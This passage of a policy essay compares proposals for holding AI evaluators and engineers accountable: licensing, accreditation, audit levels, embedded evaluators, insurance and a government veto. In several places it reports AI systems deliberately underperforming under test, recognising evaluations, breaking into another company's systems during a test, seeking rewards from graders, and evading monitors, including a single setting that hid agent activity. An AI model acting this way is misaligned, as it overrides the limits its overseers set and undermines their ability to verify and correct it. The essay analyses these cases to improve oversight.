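A pollution reading is unusually easy to check. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre for fine particles. Pollution varies from day to day, but the differences average out over many readings.

AI evaluators can repeat some tests in this way. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 90% of dangerous requests, a second team can send the same requests to the same version and see whether it gets a similar figure. This would catch evaluators who invent results or skip tests, but it would not show whether the requests were well chosen or whether a more skilled tester could have got round the safeguards. Often there is also no agreed limit to compare the result with.

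A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. PIP's staff hid the gel when they knew auditors were coming, and GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform when testers told it to evade monitoring. Surprise visits solve this problem with people, but a model may recognise even an unannounced test from its contents. Repeating the test would then produce the same misleading result.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the study's first year, and most could do similar work. Few organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, and some specialise in one kind of danger. A regulator could still choose among qualified evaluators for each kind of test. Langenbucher proposes modelling independence rules for AI gatekeepers on those for notified bodies, but the PIP case shows that a certifier can meet formal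 independence rules while its client chooses and pays it.

Checking 20% of readings worked in Gujarat because each auditor took so many, but an AI evaluator who skewed a single crucial report would have an 80% chance of escaping such a check. Because there are few major models, a regulator could afford to have a second team repeat the main tests on every one, provided developers gave that team the same access as the first.

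The simplest lesson from PIP for AI is to check that the product on sale is the one the inspector approved. An evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model, and an inspector could later check it against the version in use. A mismatch would show that the original test results might no longer apply, but it would not prove wrongdoing, because developers often have good reasons to update a model.

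## Proposals to license AI engineers and bind AI evaluators

Reformers disagree about whom AI law should bind. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma would give individual engineers duties like those that a medical licence gives doctors. Most others want outside firms to audit, certify or insure developers. Few reformers would keep a model off the market solely because a gatekeeper refused to approve it.

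### A licence for AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma proposes that only licensed engineers should build commercial AI products. An engineer whose work fell below the profession's standards could lose their licence and owe damages to people the product harmed.

One of Sharma's main examples is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19, which produced hundreds within months. A review of 731 systems found only five that predicted patients' outcomes adequately in studies with a low risk of bias, and another review found none of 62 fit for clinical use. Hospitals were already using some of these tools. Sharma blames basic errors in training and testing, which engineers might have avoided if they had faced malpractice claims. Other experts could recognise these errors, but they can't always recognise mistakes in testing the most advanced models.

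The licence would cover people who build products for the public, not academics, open-source contributors or engineers doing experimental work in research labs. A federal licensing board would settle the details. Sharma says that training a model must count as AI engineering but leaves open whether testing one does, so safety staff might not need a licence. The research exemption could be a bigger gap. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 did so during an internal test, not while serving customers.

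The board and professional associations would write the standards, with different ones for uses such as medicine and national security. Sharma would model them on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to produce. AI standards would have to be written much faster. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, or about 20 in six years. Sharma accepts that no profession has complete standards, but thinks even incomplete ones can prohibit the worst practices.

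Courts would judge engineers by "customary care", the standard they usually apply to doctors. A jury in an ordinary negligence case can decide that a whole industry's habits are careless, but in a malpractice case it has to respect what competent members of the profession normally do, as other experts describe it. An engineer with an unusual view would not be liable if responsible experts supported that view. Sharma thinks this would protect careful engineers from jurors who don't understand the work, and says courts won't apply the standard to AI engineers until those engineers need licences.

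A standard of customary care is risky in a field with so few employers. If every leading developer tests its models for two weeks, two weeks meets the standard, even if it is far too short. Jack Gillum, who sealed the plans for the Hyatt Regency walkways, relied on engineers' custom in his defence. He lost, but a court bound by custom might have cleared him.

Licensed engineers could also cite their professional duties when refusing an order. Sharma compares them to doctors, who can refuse a hospital's demand to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. In an October 2026 interview with Chris Gosier, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, Sharma said the profession would let engineers "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign". That would have given Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, who quit Anthropic and OpenAI, another way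 to object. But a manager could still give the work to a more willing colleague unless the profession's rule clearly required every licensed engineer to refuse.

Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give managers a reason not to order reckless work. This arrangement would also shift much of the financial penalty away from engineers, so the main personal deterrent would be the risk of losing their licence.

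### Sharma's answer to the charge of protectionism

Licensing can protect a profession's income more than the public. Sharma concedes that some American licences, such as those for hair braiding, are hard to defend, and that cosmetologists need about ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she argues that critics generalise from the worst cases, and that even the harshest critics accept licensing where it improves safety enough to justify the cost.

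She sees three ways an AI profession could put its own interests before the public's: lowering its standards, failing to enforce them, and keeping out competitors. To prevent this, she would put as many outsiders as practising engineers on the board, fund it properly, and make its disciplinary process more open. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that state licensing boards can face antitrust claims, which gives the government a way to challenge rules that merely exclude competitors.

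These safeguards should work better against unfair entry rules than against weak safety standards. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection and can complain, but outsiders may not realise that an approved test is too easy. Lay members would depend on experts to tell them, and many of those experts would work for companies that would face higher costs under a harder test.

Sharma called professionalisation "not a quick fix" in the interview. She thinks engineers from different companies first need places to meet and share information, because that is how professions develop. Her article mostly covered harms such as bias and misinformation, and she said she had not expected "rogue AI" so soon.

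### Accreditation instead of strict liability

A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that both auditor and client know well. Langenbucher argues that AI gatekeepers can't yet do this, because experts disagree about what terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" mean. A strictly liable gatekeeper would struggle to predict which judgements a court would later call errors. Insurance would be expensive, and the gatekeeper might protect itself by recommending precautions that weren't worth their cost.

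Gatekeepers also tend to see only part of a system. Economists often favour strict liability for whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost, but an evaluator with access to only one aspect of a model is unlikely to be that party. The public may still take its certificate as approval of the whole product.

Reputation won't necessarily keep these gatekeepers honest. A new evaluation firm has little reputation to lose and may find leniency the easiest way to win its first clients. Large accounting firms have more to lose, but they may also want to sell consulting to the developers they assess.

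Langenbucher would therefore regulate gatekeepers before anything goes wrong. The government would accredit firms that met requirements for competence and independence, as the EU does with the notified bodies that certify medical devices. The firms would publish their general methods and standards, while each developer would receive a certificate or score that revealed little about its technology. Outsiders could then criticise a poor method without seeing the developer's secrets. Langenbucher accepts that evaluators would lose some of their competitive advantage by publishing their methods, and that standards might be fixed too early. Developers could also train models to pass published tests, so evaluators would need to keep some test questions secret.

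She would also put a body between the evaluator and the developer's managers, modelled on the committee of directors that oversees a company's auditor. Its members would need to be independent and understand AI, and she admits that such people are hard to find. She suggests starting with a board committee on AI, an internal team, or a director who can translate between the two sides. Gomez and colleagues examine a related option, an internal audit department that reports directly to the board. This could help a safety engineer whose manager was suppressing a finding.

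TÜV Rheinland was accredited but did not notice that PIP had stopped buying the approved gel for its breast implants. Langenbucher argues against strict liability, but her argument is compatible with negligence claims against a certifier that ignores an obvious warning. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but she thinks this is more likely to cover claims by the developer than by injured members of the public.

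### Four levels of audit

Audits can vary greatly in what they can rule out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these differences clear. The paper accompanied the launch of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits and whose founder used to lead policy work at OpenAI (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

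| Level | Typical length | Auditors' access | What auditors can do | When feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model and a few internal documents | Find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internal workings, safety records and staff | Repeat the company's tests and check whether it followed its own rules | 2026 |
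| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Review major decisions as the company makes them | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including computer hardware | Look for deliberate deception, using several independent teams and surprise inspections | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates are the authors' estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

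An auditor at AAL-1 might report finding no evidence in three weeks that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is much weaker than reporting that the model can't help, because a more skilled tester might get it to do so. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that the company's own test results were genuine and that it had followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

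Neither level is designed to catch a company determined to deceive its auditor, as PIP was. Both levels can still catch carelessness, which may be the more common problem.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, not just individual models. A developer might protect its public product well but fail to secure the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

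Under the proposal, a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would check the auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's recent budget cuts and change of members show that such a body needs lasting political support. The proposal also includes safe harbours, which are legal protections for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. These protections would be limited to avoid a gap in liability.

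Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs with developers, and people leaving developers would have to wait before becoming auditors. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a friendly auditor. But the proposal has no settled replacement for having the developer pay, and calls for urgent work on alternatives. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluation organisations are small enough for payment by developers to be a serious problem.

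None of the paper's eight main recommendations would make a release depend on passing an audit. The closest is a proposal that governments require audits when they buy AI. That could matter a lot to a developer that wants defence contracts, but it wouldn't stop the developer from selling the same model to everyone else.

### Evaluators inside the developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work in the developer's offices, with much the same access as its own safety researchers. The evaluators could test internal systems, read incident reports and question staff.

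METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitor. The monitor was also missing the work of subagents, the helpers an agent delegates tasks to. Anthropic fixed this second flaw in less than a day. An evaluator who could only send questions to the finished model would have been very unlikely to find either flaw.

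A second trial was more restricted. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement.

Working beside a developer's staff for months could make evaluators reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues discuss several safeguards:

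- **Rotation:** Different evaluators could carry out successive reviews. If there are too few to rotate, colleagues who don't work at the developer could check the findings.
- **Cooling-off periods:** Evaluators could have to wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed or one of its competitors.
- **Conflicts of interest:** Evaluators would disclose and manage financial, professional and personal ties. The authors oppose excluding everyone who has ever had a connection to a leading developer, because too few experts would remain.
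- **Pay:** Evaluators would avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and could not accept payments that depended on their findings.

The contract could also contain a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing as long as they stay within the agreed scope. An evaluator with permission to try to break out of a secure test environment would then not have to worry about the developer suing them for hacking. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a customer whose data leaked during the test might still sue.

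Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrassed it, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. This would be a big improvement on METR's arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI had to approve the whole post.

Evaluators would report their findings to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. The proposal would eventually add reports to government for particularly serious cases, though this may make developers less willing to volunteer. Evaluators would also keep any whistleblowing rights they have and be protected from retaliation by both their own organisation and the developer.

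The paper compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors who work full-time at American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. Slaughterhouse inspectors can halt work by leaving, because the law forbids slaughtering animals for food without an inspector present, but an AI developer could carry on working if its embedded evaluators walked out in protest. Developers could also end a voluntary arrangement, though doing so just after a bad report would look terrible.

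### Insurers with money at stake

Some American politicians want licensed private firms to check AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such firms to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five firms, whose certificates would help developers in court but would not fully protect them.

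Under these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the firms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Developers could still shop around for a cheap policy, but an insurer that ignored danger to win their business would have to pay for the resulting harm, whereas a lenient auditor might lose only a client.

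Insurers can also benefit from safety measures that help people other than the customer who pays for them. Another post from the Institute for Law & AI uses fire insurance as an example. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, so a company that insures the whole street has more reason to encourage fireproofing than any single homeowner does. An insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that all of them could use.

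Insurers, however, don't know how to price these risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers couldn't verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it.

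One argument for the FRONTIER Act, made in Fortune (2026), is that independent verification would give insurers a trusted basis for judging catastrophic risks. If so, insurers would still need evaluators and could hire them directly. An evaluator working for an insurer would have less reason to please the developer.

Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because a policy has a limit. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and its model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $15 million test that prevented the disaster would save the public an expected $1 billion but the insurer only $10 million, so the insurer would not pay for it. An insurer could also refuse to cover the model. If the law required insurance, that refusal would block the release, but the government would then face pressure to grant an exemption, as the SEC did in 2010 when rating agencies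 refused to accept liability.

### A government power to stop

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that the government be able to block a model's deployment if an independent auditor found its risks unacceptable, according to Insurance Business's *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. An adverse report would carry much more weight than METR's findings do today, but the government would still decide whether to block the model.

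In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation for all the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is long enough for an AAL-1 audit but probably too short for an AAL-2 audit, unless the auditors were already inside the company.

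Blocking training has an advantage over blocking a public release, because employees and internal agents can use a dangerous model long before customers do. But it requires officials to judge a model that doesn't fully exist yet. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape regulation to suit itself. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic could afford to comply with rules that a smaller competitor couldn't. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would help, since the companies that train them already spend enormous sums.

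*Guardrails for growth*, a report that month from a British House of Commons committee, also dealt with verification, whistleblowers and a power to stop.

### Who pays, who can block and who is liable

| Proposal | Who picks and pays the gatekeeper | Whether refusal blocks release | Who answers for mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma | Developer employs the engineer | Only if the law requires a licensed engineer's approval and no other engineer will give it | The engineer, who may lose the licence and owe damages |
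| Langenbucher | Usually the developer, from a list of accredited firms | Only where the law requires a certificate | The firm |
| Brundage and colleagues | The developer, until someone develops a better system | No | The audit firm, which may lose accreditation |
| Charnock and colleagues | The developer agrees terms with the evaluator | No | A senior safety employee is accountable inside the company for its response |
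| Institute for Law & AI | The developer buys insurance | Only if the law forbids release without insurance | The insurer, which pays claims |

Amodei's plan would add a government veto but place its main duties on companies. Of these plans, only Sharma's would make individuals personally liable, and the engineers it covers would still depend on the developer for their salaries. The outside evaluators in the other plans would be more independent but would risk less personally.

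Legislators could combine these ideas by requiring a licensed evaluator, chosen by a regulator and paid from a levy on developers, to approve each release. This approval would be the closest thing in AI to a structural engineer's seal, and the evaluator would have the kind of independence that helped auditors in Gujarat report pollution honestly. But the system would put great pressure on a few people, whose refusal could cost a developer billions of dollars. Without a quick way to refer disputed cases elsewhere, they might approve models they had doubts about to avoid a fight.

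### When a good test result does not settle the matter

An AI evaluator usually has to infer how a model will behave from a limited number of tests, whereas a structural engineer can calculate whether a steel connection will carry a load. Charnock and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, an experimental Anthropic model that sought rewards from the systems that grade its work. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment (a serious conflict between the model's goals and its developer's), but the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

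Models can also recognise tests. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model can learn to leave bad behaviour out of its written reasoning, so someone who tests only the finished model may miss signs that were visible halfway through training.

To see what this means for a professional duty, suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. They have a test that exposes 60% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous is

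(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

Passing a test is evidence that a model is safe, but it may not be enough to justify release. In the earlier example of a model that could cause $20 billion of harm, release was worthwhile only if the probability of danger was below about 0.5%. Evaluators would need four such tests to reach that level, even if the tests failed independently. The failures probably wouldn't be independent, because a model that can hide its behaviour from one test may be able to hide it from the others.

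Competent evaluators will therefore sometimes approve a model that turns out to be dangerous. Strict liability would punish them as well as careless ones. A customary-care standard would protect them, but it might also protect a profession whose usual tests were inadequate. An ordinary negligence rule would let a court fault the profession's usual practices, but judges would struggle to tell a reasonable judgement from a lucky or unlucky guess.

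A more workable duty could require evaluators to certify which version they tested, which tests they ran, what the results were and which dangers they could not rule out. An evaluator who honestly described an uncertain result would not be in breach, whatever the model did later. Somebody else, such as a regulator, would still have to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable.

These certificates would also need expiry conditions. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date faster than findings about a company's security systems or governance, because users keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true. An evaluator shouldn't be liable for a model that the developer changed a week after the test, but might have to withdraw the certificate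 after learning of the change.

### Signing for work that an AI did

A signature traditionally means that the signer did the work or supervised those who did. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line.

The volume of code makes thorough review very hard. Anthropic's daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 were more than 45 times their 2024 level. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for more than 4,500. Reviewing them at 300 lines an hour would take more than 15 hours a day.

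This would be no excuse under the Missouri court's rule that Gillum had to answer for the plans he sealed. Sharma would similarly make the person who gives final approval responsible for everything from the training data to the attempts to break the model's safeguards. A clear rule like this prevents a developer from blaming the AI, which can't lose a licence or pay damages. But it can make the signer a scapegoat for faults that nobody in that position could have found. Michael Teal, who approved Boeing's redesign of MCAS, didn't understand what he was approving even though human engineers had done the work.

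Safety testing has the same problem. METR and Redwood had so much material to analyze when they investigated the Hugging Face incident that they had to give a substantial part of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Developers also use models to grade other models during training. A grader might make mistakes or, as Charnock and colleagues warn, help the model it is grading hide misalignment. An evaluator who signs the final report may therefore be relying on what one AI reported about another.

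Reading a random sample helps only a little. If an AI hides flaws in ten changes to the code and an engineer reads 5% of all changes, the engineer has a 40% chance of reading at least one of the ten. The engineer then has to recognise the flaw, which may be subtle. Checking the most sensitive code more heavily would improve the odds, as long as the AI didn't decide which code was sensitive.

A human signature could still be useful if it covered things a person can verify. The signer might confirm that people had read every change to the monitoring system, that a separate team had checked the AI graders against human judgements, and that nobody had dismissed a serious warning without explanation. The report would have to identify the work that only AI had checked. A licensing board could then punish a false statement without deciding whether the whole model was safe.

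Such a rule would slow developers down, since people would have to finish those checks before anyone could sign. Developers would want to shorten the list of checks or hand more of them to AI, so someone outside the company would have to control the list. The signer would also need the right to refuse when there hadn't been enough time, because otherwise the signature would be little evidence that the model had been properly checked.
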